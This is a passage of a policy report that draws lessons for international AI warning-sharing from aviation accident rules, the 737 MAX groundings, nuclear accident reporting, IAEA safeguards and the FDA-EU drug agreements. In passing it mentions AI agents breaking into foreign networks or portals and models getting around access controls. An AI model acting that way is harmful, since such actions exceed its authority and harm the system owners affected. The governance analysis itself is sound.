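The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. It must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft "with a minimum of delay", even if its information is incomplete. These rules are in Annex 13, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010). ICAO has since replaced that edition, but the main deadlines still apply.

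Each of those countries may send a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes. A country whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights. The investigating country must send a preliminary report to the countries involved and to ICAO within 30 days, and must immediately pass on anything that directly affects safety. It can keep the preliminary report confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but should publish a final report within 12 months if possible.

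Countries often miss the last deadline. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, found final reports for only 96 of the 214 accidents between 2018 and 2022. In June 2023 it urged governments to do better, as Campbell (2023) reports in *IATA calls on governments to fulfil their treaty obligations*.

Investigators can recommend urgent action to any country's authorities at any time. The recipient has 90 days to describe what it has done or is considering, or explain why it will do nothing. AI developers have no general duty to respond to outside testers in this way.

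### Reports without blame

The sole aim of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents, and the annex states that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Investigators must keep witness statements, medical details and cockpit voice recordings out of other proceedings, unless a judicial authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to this and future investigations. Annex 19 extends similar protection to safety data that governments and airlines collect before an accident happens, with exceptions for conduct such as gross negligence. An amendment to Annex 19, due to apply from 26 November 2026, strengthens its provisions on exchanging safety information.

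The United States learned the value of such reports in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA still runs the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with FAA funding, and removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others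 send in about 100,000 reports a year.

The system offers limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, acted inadvertently and has had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. NASA can't use the reports to calculate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary and people may report some mistakes more readily than others.

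### Audits and borrowed approvals

ICAO has audited governments' oversight of aviation since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a way to make airlines correct problems. ICAO publishes scores and tells all its members about "significant safety concerns". It announced one about Thailand in June 2015 and lifted it in October 2017. The United States separately downgraded Thailand in December 2015, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new American routes until 2025. A poor assessment can therefore cost a country money even though ICAO can't fine it.

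Regulators also rely on one another's approvals, because repeating the years of work needed to certify an airliner in every country would be wasteful. A regulator that relies on another uses the other's assessment in place of its own but keeps the final decision. Medicines regulators do the same with foreign factory inspections. Under the bilateral agreements that FAA (1982) describes, the importing country "shall give the same validity to the certification" as if its own authority had made it, but may add its own requirements.

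### The first 737 MAX crash

The Boeing 737 MAX tested both the duty to share and the habit of reliance. Boeing fitted the aircraft with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The sensor had given a false reading, and MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

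The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air crash. The agency warned that one faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands, and told pilots which existing procedure to follow. Foreign regulators received the directive quickly, whereas OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia of the Medicare incident. But the directive didn't name MCAS, the software behind those commands, and Boeing described it to airlines only a few days later.

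On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of up to 45 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing a year later.

The estimate of fifteen crashes assumed a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying, so by simple proportion it implied a crash risk of roughly 1% over the next 14 weeks, which made the case for grounding less obvious than the total suggests. The second crash came at the end of those 14 weeks. That could have been very bad luck, but the estimate was more likely far too low. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

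Annex 8 didn't clearly oblige the FAA to send the estimate to anyone. The duty covers information that the State of Design "has found" necessary, and the FAA had decided the directive was enough. Another regulator might also have accepted a 1% risk, but it would have needed the estimate to decide.

### Who grounded the aircraft first?

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll from the model's two crashes to 346. Regulators outside the United States acted without waiting for proof that the crashes had the same cause.

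| Date in March 2019 | Decisions |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China and Indonesia order their airlines to stop flying the aircraft; the FAA tells other regulators that it is still airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU and India ban or ground it; the FAA says that it has no basis for doing so |
| 13 March | Canada bans it, citing satellite tracking data, and the United States grounds it hours later |

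On 12 March the FAA added that no other authority had given it data that would justify action. This was fair, since the first countries to act had little evidence beyond two similar crashes of a new aircraft. But the FAA had its own estimate from December, and the countries that relied on the agency didn't need certainty to ground the aircraft for a few days.

American pilots had also complained about the 737 MAX through NASA's reporting system. One wrote in November 2018 that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Some reports described the nose dropping with the autopilot on. MCAS doesn't operate then, so those reports weren't evidence of the same fault. But the complaint about the manual was a useful warning about how little crews knew.

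### What the other regulators found

The FAA invited regulators from nine other jurisdictions, including China, Indonesia and the EU, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that MCAS went from fairly mild to much more aggressive during development, while some safety documents stayed the same. Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from a draft of the pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training didn't fully understand the system.

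The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered delegation normal, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees. A foreign regulator that accepted the FAA's certificate was therefore relying indirectly on Boeing. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing leadership among regulators.

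Three other findings concern the warning itself:

- **Crews differ.** Boeing had assumed that pilots would immediately correct the forces on the controls. The assumption made no allowance for differences in training between countries. American airline pilots generally needed 1,500 hours of experience, while some countries let co-pilots fly with only a commercial licence.
- **People don't always follow instructions.** After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, the FAA ordered crews to put on oxygen masks when an altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector was later aboard a flight when the warning sounded, and the crew didn't put them on.
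- **A second crash is worse than the first.** Some members recommended cutting the risk that the FAA tolerates after a fatal crash to between 10% and 25% of its normal limit.

Secrecy rules had also slowed the exchange of information. Under Annex 13, the FAA couldn't reveal the progress of the Indonesian investigation without Indonesia's consent, much as originator control restricts the sharing of classified reports. The FAA could still use what it learned to issue a safety order, so other countries received an instruction without all the reasoning behind it. Officials also withheld information from the review team, saying the investigations were still open.

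### How reliance changed

When the FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, other regulators didn't rely on its decision alone. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review. The new software compares two sensors and activates only once each time they detect a problem.

EASA flew its own tests and took another ten weeks. It let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and barred the aircraft from certain precision approaches. Canada also set its own conditions. China didn't clear the aircraft until December 2021, and its airlines resumed commercial flights in 2023. Trade tensions with the United States may have contributed to that delay, and this kind of political influence is a danger of letting each country decide for itself.

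Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems to the FAA. The bilateral agreements survived, and regulators still accept most of one another's routine work, but EASA now examines more of the evidence itself for new or critical systems. This division of labour makes sense for AI institutes too. Britain could accept the results of an American test of whether a model invents facts, but repeat an American test of whether it can take over a power company's network.

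### A duty to countries that aren't allies

The country that produces a frontier model is in much the same position as the State of Design. It has the best access to the product and its maker, while people elsewhere bear part of the risk. In aviation, the State of Design has a legal duty to warn every country that registers the aircraft. Kenya is entitled to the same directive about a Boeing as Britain, and doesn't have to offer any intelligence in return.

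The war in Ukraine has restricted this sharing but not ended it. After Russia invaded in 2022, Western countries imposed sanctions that affected support for the many Boeing and Airbus aircraft in Russian fleets. Flight Safety Foundation (2023) warned about the consequences for safety. The EU's sanctions bar manufacturers from giving Russian airlines technical help, which EASA says includes safety information. Russian airlines can still read airworthiness directives, because these are public. Manufacturers may also receive fault reports from Russian airlines, as long as they send no technical information back.

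A public warning therefore reached Russia even when private support had stopped. A producing country could likewise send AI warnings to an adversary while withholding technical help. The 737 MAX case suggests changing the aviation rule so that a producing country with a serious estimate of the danger has to tell other governments if it decides to take no further action, and share enough of its reasoning for them to disagree.

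### Where the comparison breaks down

Aircraft types change slowly. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017, and airlines will fly the aircraft for decades. A finding about an AI model can go out of date within weeks, so a regulator couldn't spend ten weeks checking it.

A government that receives a directive can also look up the affected aircraft on its register and ground them. Nobody keeps a register of everyone who uses a hosted AI model or has downloaded an open-weight one, and a government can't stop people from running copies on their own computers. Safety information about a model would therefore have to go to every country, whereas in aviation it goes to every country that registers the aircraft type.

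A plane crash is hard to miss, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders. But a company may not notice for weeks that its AI agent has broken into a foreign network, so a 30-day deadline that starts when the incident happens would achieve little.

Airlines fly so often that regulators can estimate failure rates. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. AISI often has only ten attempts on a simulated network to work from and, unlike faulty sensors, attackers change their methods in response to defences. The FAA's December 2018 estimate shows that a calculation can be very wrong even with far better data.

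Aviation safety data also seldom help an attacker. A public warning that a sensor can fail is of little use to a terrorist, but airlines need it to fix the problem. The aviation rules are therefore a precedent for sending AI warnings to every country, but a much weaker one for sharing transcripts or elicitation methods, which could help an attacker.

### What writers on AI have borrowed

The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor described in a 2020 paper, is modeled on aviation's accident records. It collects public reports of harm to help developers avoid repeating one another's mistakes. It is useful for visible failures but can't include near misses that only the developer has seen. A closer copy of the American reporting system would let a developer's employees report near misses to a body with no power to punish them. Immunity for reporting would have to be as narrow as a pilot's,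 since a company shouldn't be able to avoid liability for a reckless release by reporting it.

Robert Trager and colleagues drew on ICAO's audits instead when they proposed an international AI organisation in 2023. It would certify governments' oversight of AI rather than individual companies or models, and countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Thailand's experience supports the idea that lost business can push a government to improve. But it's easier to turn away an aircraft than a model that arrives over the internet, and the proposal would need the United States and China to accept inspection. A good score also wouldn't guarantee good judgement, as the United States did well in ICAO's audits and still missed the danger of MCAS.

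*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes aviation safety reporting among the existing systems AI governance could learn from. The paper assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they are in use, and rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself. Aviation's reporting rules have a similar weakness, since they work well for a pilot who made an honest mistake and wants to prevent the next one, but a government secretly using a model to attack its neighbours has no reason to report it.

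## What does nuclear power teach about sharing warnings?

Before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, engineers had described a crucial part of each problem in writing, but the operators on duty didn't know about it.

### A valve that stuck twice

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. The pressure fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. The operators took the rising level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water and interfered with the emergency pumps. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so there was no serious harm.

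A similar valve stuck open on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. This one was running at nearly full power, and the leak lasted over two hours. The operators cut the emergency flow of cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and part of the core melted. According to the official investigation, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not reduced the flow.

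Three people had warned of this mistake more than a year before the accident.

| Who knew | What they wrote | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | Fuel damage was "quite possible, perhaps probable" if this happened at full power, and operators needed clearer instructions | Another department worried that the new instructions could cause a different problem, and nobody answered its question in time |
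| An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator | Operators were likely to make this mistake | The NRC didn't tell the power companies |
| An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company | Rising water and falling pressure could mislead operators | Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never told its other customers |

Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the manufacturer's plants before the accident, and it hadn't told its customers about those failures either.

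Even if a warning had reached Three Mile Island, it might have gone no further. The Kemeny Commission found that the people who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and sometimes took months to pass them on. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. A ministry would have the same problem if it received a technical warning about an AI model but had no staff who could understand it.

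### The emergency rods at Ignalina

Operators of the Soviet RBMK reactors at Chernobyl stopped the chain reaction by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below them, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up for the first few seconds. In the wrong conditions, the emergency shutdown could therefore increase the reactor's power.

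Engineers measured this effect in late 1983 while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also measured it at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded, according to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*.

On 2 February 1984, the institute that had designed the reactor wrote to officials and several plants. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has an unofficial translation of the letter, which lists Chernobyl's director among the recipients. The site attributes the letter to Ignalina's operators, but the letterhead is the institute's. The institute called the effect "a known phenomenon" and wrote that it had never appeared when all the rods dropped together, because some were always partly inserted. It suggested a limit of 150 fully raised rods, out of the 211 in a reactor like Unit 4. A busy director could easily have found the letter reassuring.

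The proposed limit never came into force. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Those conditions occurred on 26 April 1986, during a test at Unit 4 with nearly all the rods raised. The advisers think lowering the rods was probably decisive, though they can't be certain. The limit might not have been enough anyway, since a Soviet commission found it would have allowed a much smaller safety margin than the existing rules did.

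Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documentation didn't mention the effect. A Soviet court had convicted him over the accident, so he had a motive to blame the designers. But his account and the letter can both be true, because a plant's director can receive a warning that is never added to the operators' instructions.

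When Soviet experts explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign colleagues in August 1986, they blamed the operators and left out the role of the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the explanation plausible and based their first report on it. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect only in 1987. Other countries had received a detailed Soviet report but learned the wrong lesson from it.

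Babcock & Wilcox never sent its warning. The Soviet institute sent one, but nobody checked whether the plants had acted on it. Even with a perfect channel to its allies, an AI safety institute could send a warning and have nobody check whether they acted on it.

### Operators who inspect one another

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and rates the plant. INPO also studies incidents, recommends changes to all its members and checks on later visits whether members have made them.

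The reports are confidential, so staff find it easier to admit problems to the visitors. But chief executives hear how their plants compare with others, and a poor rating can raise a company's insurance costs. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years. It then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and its two top executives soon left.

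INPO can also miss problems, as both it and the NRC did at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977. In March 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s, partly because unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably contributed, but we can't tell how much from these figures, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and better-run companies bought many of the plants.

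The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended the idea to other countries in 1989. It has over 100 members, including companies from the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, and covers nearly every commercial reactor in the world. About every four years, its teams review each plant, also in confidence. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, they concentrated on how people ran a plant rather than whether its design could withstand a tsunami. WANO later added some aspects of design to the reviews.

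The Frontier Model Forum's members share jailbreaks and other findings, but they haven't announced anything like INPO's visits or ratings. Such a system would be harder for them to set up than it was for American power companies in 1979. Most of those companies had local monopolies, so they could help one another without losing customers, while AI developers compete for the same customers. The power companies also had a regulator that could close a plant if private criticism failed, and CAISI has no such power over AI developers.

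### When must a government speak up?

Chernobyl's reactor exploded early on a Saturday. On Monday morning, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, after Sweden had asked about it.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and more than 120 countries have since joined. A country must notify others if an accident meets three conditions:

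1. It has released radioactive material or is likely to.
2. The material has crossed a border or may do so.
3. It could matter for radiation safety in another country.

The country must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must also promptly send the information it has about the cause and likely course of the accident, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and steps to protect the public. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence. Each country must have a contact point, and the IAEA's must be available around the clock. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

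The convention wouldn't have required anyone to report the stuck valve at Davis-Besse or the rod measurements at Ignalina, because neither threatened to send radiation across a border at the time. An AI convention with a similar trigger would require a report if an agent had broken into a foreign portal, but not if a test showed that a model could.

Countries that detect a release can't always identify its source. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up harmless levels of radioactive ruthenium-106. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none reported an accident that could explain it. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The convention may not have applied, because the levels outside Russia were so low, but the case shows that a government can keep silent even when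 its neighbours have measurements.

### Reports with few readers

The International Reporting System for Operating Experience collects reports of less serious events that the convention leaves out. The IAEA runs it with the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly rich countries. A national coordinator, often at the regulator, sends a description of an event, its causes and what others could learn from it. More than 30 countries take part, and they have filed over 4,000 reports since the early 1980s.

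Only approved users in the participating countries and organisations can read the full reports, while the public gets a summary every few years. Restricting access lets engineers discuss mistakes and equipment in detail. But reporting is voluntary in practice, and 4,000 reports in over 40 years is only about 100 a year from more than 400 reactors.

Readers may also decide that a report doesn't concern them. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. The event was well known among nuclear regulators, and French plants strengthened their flood defences. The defences at Fukushima remained inadequate, and in 2011 a tsunami flooded most of the plant's emergency generators and the equipment that distributed their power.

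Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, to tell the public how severe an accident is. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Governments rate their own accidents, sometimes slowly. Japan first rated Fukushima 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident. France's regulator had already said on the fourth day that it looked like a 6. An AI scale would need common criteria and a second opinion, because an agency under pressure may rate its own incident too low. Services Australia, for instance, rated the intrusion into its Medicare portal "low".

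Governments also review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996 and has more than 90 members. Every three years, each government writes a report on its nuclear safety. Other governments send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting whose debates are confidential. The convention does not provide for fines, and its members have resisted making it stricter. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment on bringing older reactors closer to modern safety standards, but in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

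### What may an inspector see?

The IAEA also checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. These checks, called safeguards, are the closest precedent for an international body that holds sensitive technical data from rival states. More than 180 countries have safeguards agreements, and the agency carries out around 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. Inspectors sometimes enter uranium enrichment plants, where the machines are commercially secret and could help a country build a bomb.

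The standard agreement protects the inspected country in several ways:

- The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs.
- A country can keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there.
- It can reject individual inspectors, though repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries.
- The agency may not give what it learns to other governments. The board can receive specific information that it needs for its work, and staff can see what their duties require.
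- The agency may publish summaries if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

In the early 1980s, countries with enrichment technology agreed on how to let inspectors into the most sensitive halls of their plants. Inspectors may enter at short notice, a limited number of times a year, to look for signs that the plant is making bomb-grade uranium, but they may not study how the machines work. A 1997 addition to the agreements lets countries arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment or turning off screens.

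AI institutes that test a model jointly in a secure building could use similar rules. A board could learn that the model had passed a danger threshold without learning how it had done so. But the IAEA's rules don't give other countries a right to the findings, so an AI body would need to add a duty to warn them.

Confidential IAEA information has sometimes leaked. The agency reported in 2025 that Iran had obtained and analysed highly confidential agency documents years earlier. In 2012 hackers published contact details of experts who worked with the IAEA. The agency said the details had come from an old server and that no safeguards data had been lost. Its restricted reports on Iran often reach journalists within hours of going to member governments, so a secure computer system gives limited protection to a document sent to dozens of governments.

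Iran has also accused the agency of passing information to Israel, which the agency denies and nobody has publicly proved. But in the 1990s the United States did use another UN inspection body, the commission searching Iraq for banned weapons, as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem if its members' intelligence agencies supplied its staff or equipment.

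### An IAEA for AI?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the Network. It would start with evaluations and later monitor whether countries' own rules kept training safe and secure, eventually by inspecting data centres. Countries without certified regulation would not be allowed to import advanced chips. Belfield compares this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards.

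The proposal relies on chips because they are easier to track than software. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of equipment controlled by an international group of nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59. An auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the model, much as a safeguards inspector checks uranium without studying the centrifuge.

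Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computation, and accepts that the case weakens if it doesn't. Kimi K3 already raises some doubt about the chip incentive, because it came from a country that faces American limits on advanced chips but was only months behind the best American models on some cyber tests. Counting chips is also a poor way to learn what a finished model can do, so somebody would still have to run a test like Zero Energy.

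The AI agency would also need the United States and China to accept inspections. The NPT recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, along with three other countries, and doesn't require any of the five to do this. They let the IAEA inspect only the facilities they choose. The United States and Britain exchange weapon designs directly, not through the IAEA. Safeguards therefore apply mainly to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would matter most in the United States and China, which lead the field.

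*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of the analyses stress its limits, such as its trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring fast-changing software. In one of the works, Baker is more hopeful and argues that inspectors could verify an AI treaty if they concentrated on chips. In another, Sastry and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

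Hatz defends the analogy anyway, because learning that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also useful. That is true, but it makes the analogy hard to fault, since it counts as useful whether or not the policy would work. The review shows how researchers use nuclear history, but doesn't test whether the policies they derive from it would work.

### Safety reports and weapons inspections

Hatz treats domestic safety regulation separately from arms control, and finds the work on safety more optimistic. The distinction also matters for information sharing, because a plant manager who reports a stuck valve wants to prevent the next accident, as do other managers, while a weapons inspector has to allow for a government that is hiding something. WANO can therefore rely on confidential advice from colleagues, but the IAEA needs seals, cameras and its own measurements.

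An exchange among AI institutes is mostly of the first kind. Testers who find a fault in an evaluation, or a model that gets around access controls, can warn one another without first agreeing how to detect cheating. Waiting for an AI equivalent of the IAEA may delay these warnings for decades. But members shouldn't treat a lack of reports as proof that no government is developing a model for attacks.

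Some safety information is also sensitive. Hatz cites research by Ding, who studied American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China and found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

### What can't be counted or detected

Nuclear power has few operators, and their reactors are at known sites. Few companies train frontier models, too, and Belfield estimates that governments would need to oversee only five to ten. This part of the comparison fails for open-weight models, because no association could visit everyone who runs one.

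Safeguards also depend on a material that inspectors can measure. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and compares what a plant has received and used with what is left, so inspectors may notice if some is missing. Someone who steals a model's weights copies them and leaves the originals in place, so there is no shortage to find.

Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident because radiation crossed the border, but no foreign monitor can detect that a company in California has trained a model that can take over a power company's network. An AI convention would therefore need a trigger that the developer or a tester can observe, such as a model crossing an agreed threshold in an evaluation. A work by Ortega in Hatz's review recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had no such list in 1977 and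 were still discussing what to tell customers when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

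## What does medicine teach about sharing secret and urgent findings?

Medicines regulators, like AI safety institutes, hold secrets that belong to others, whereas nuclear operators mostly warn one another about their own plants. A company that wants to sell a new drug must give the regulator its trial results and describe how it makes the drug, and a competitor could profit from both. Even so, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) exchange this information under a promise of confidentiality rather than the rules for classified documents.

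### What may the FDA send abroad?

The FDA can share non-public information only with a foreign regulator that has signed a confidentiality commitment, a written promise to protect that information. The commitment does not oblige either regulator to share anything, according to the FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing*.

The FDA may send some information to foreign officials without the company's consent, depending on how secret it is. The rules come from a federal regulation, *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), and a federal statute that Congress loosened in 2012.

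| Information | When the FDA may share it without the company's consent |
|---|---|
| Confidential commercial information, such as unpublished trial results | When public health would benefit because the other government knew more about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality |
| Trade secrets from a factory inspection | When the other government could obtain them itself and will use them only for civil regulation |
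| Other trade secrets, such as a manufacturing process | As part of an investigation, or to alert the other government that it may need one, when a drug has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death |

Under the 2012 rules, the head of the FDA must personally certify that a foreign government can protect trade secrets before the agency shares them. A foreign scientist can also read trade secrets at the FDA's offices if a joint review requires it. The scientist must promise confidentiality and have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry, and the FDA keeps control of the documents.

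The EMA and the European Commission's health department signed their current commitment to protect the FDA's secrets in August 2017, PharmTech reported. In the text, which the FDA publishes, they promise to use the exceptions in the EU's public access law to refuse requests for those secrets. They will tell the FDA if a court or parliament demands a file, unless telling it would harm the inquiry. They may pass the FDA's trade secrets to a national regulator in the EU only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA. The text creates no legal obligations, but a leak could end the exchange.

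AI safety institutes could use similar commitments to exchange test scores and conditions without getting a security clearance for every scientist. The exception for dangerous drugs would also be worth copying, because it lets a regulator warn another country even if the company objects.

But the FDA can risk annoying a company, because the company needs FDA approval to sell its next drug. The EU's AI Office could copy the FDA more easily than most AI safety institutes could, because it doesn't depend on developers' consent as they do.

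### Who inspects the inspectors?

Regulators also visit factories to check that companies make drugs properly. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections, but never fully implemented the agreement. They tried again with an amended version in 2017.

By then the FDA had spent three years assessing European inspectors. From 2014, its experts watched EU officials audit each country's inspectorate against 78 indicators and follow its inspectors into factories. The FDA then examined each country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training records and sample reports. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) explains that a "capable" authority needs trained staff, enough money and the power to act against bad factories, but needn't follow the FDA's procedures.

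The EU finished assessing the FDA in 2017. The FDA recognised the first European inspectorates that November and the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019, according to the EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Recognition for animal medicines took until May 2026, and the agreement still doesn't cover human vaccines.

*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that by December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. *MRA*, a trade article, quotes the FDA as saying it had cut its routine inspections there by 25% that year.

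These figures show that the agreement saved work, but not that it made patients safer. A US National Academies committee that studied such agreements around the world at the FDA's request found surprisingly little data on how well they worked. The FDA hoped to spend the time it saved on riskier factories. However, *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the FDA carried out 36% fewer inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019, partly because it had lost investigators. Some of the reliance may therefore have made up for a staff shortage.

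The agreement can also help regulators oversee factories in other countries. In March 2020 the FDA began accepting European inspections in places such as China and India. Since October 2025, EU regulators have been able to decide case by case whether to postpone an inspection outside the United States if the FDA has already inspected the factory. As with aviation certificates, both sides can still check for themselves.

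For AI, the most useful feature of this agreement is that each side assesses the other's inspectors in advance. If CAISI had already judged that Japan's institute tests carefully and protects secrets, it could use a Japanese result on the day it arrived. That judgement wouldn't go out of date whenever a developer released a new model. The two institutes would have to repeat the assessment as testing methods changed, however, and the first one would need to take far less than five years.

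### One cancer drug, several decisions

In May 2019 the FDA started Project Orbis, in which several regulators review a new cancer treatment at about the same time. Australia and Canada joined the first review. Brazil, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland have since joined, according to the FDA's *Project Orbis*.

The drug company applies to each country and signs a separate letter for each foreign agency, authorising the FDA to share information about the drug. The FDA gives its reviews to the other regulators. In the closest form of cooperation, they receive the application within a month of the FDA receiving it, join calls about the evidence and attend FDA meetings. *International Regulatory Collaboration* (de Claro, 2023) explains that in the loosest form, they can use the FDA's work on a later application but hold no joint meetings. In either case, the FDA does its own full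 review and each country makes its own decision.

*Project Orbis* (2024), from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, compares 31 applications in the project with 41 outside it. In the project, the median gap between applying to the FDA and applying to Swissmedic was 33 days, compared with 168 outside it, and Swissmedic's median review took 235.5 days, compared with 314. For drugs with new active ingredients, the two regulators reached the same decision in 88% of cases in the project and 82% of cases outside it, so Swissmedic didn't simply copy the FDA.

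Some of those drugs might have moved quickly anyway. *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway* says regulators can choose drugs for the project because of their impressive results or because they meet an urgent need. Not every regulator got faster. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* reports that the median review of the project's drugs took longer than for other cancer drugs, by 23 days in Australia and 50 days in Brazil. But companies applied so much earlier in both countries that patients could probably still get the drugs sooner.

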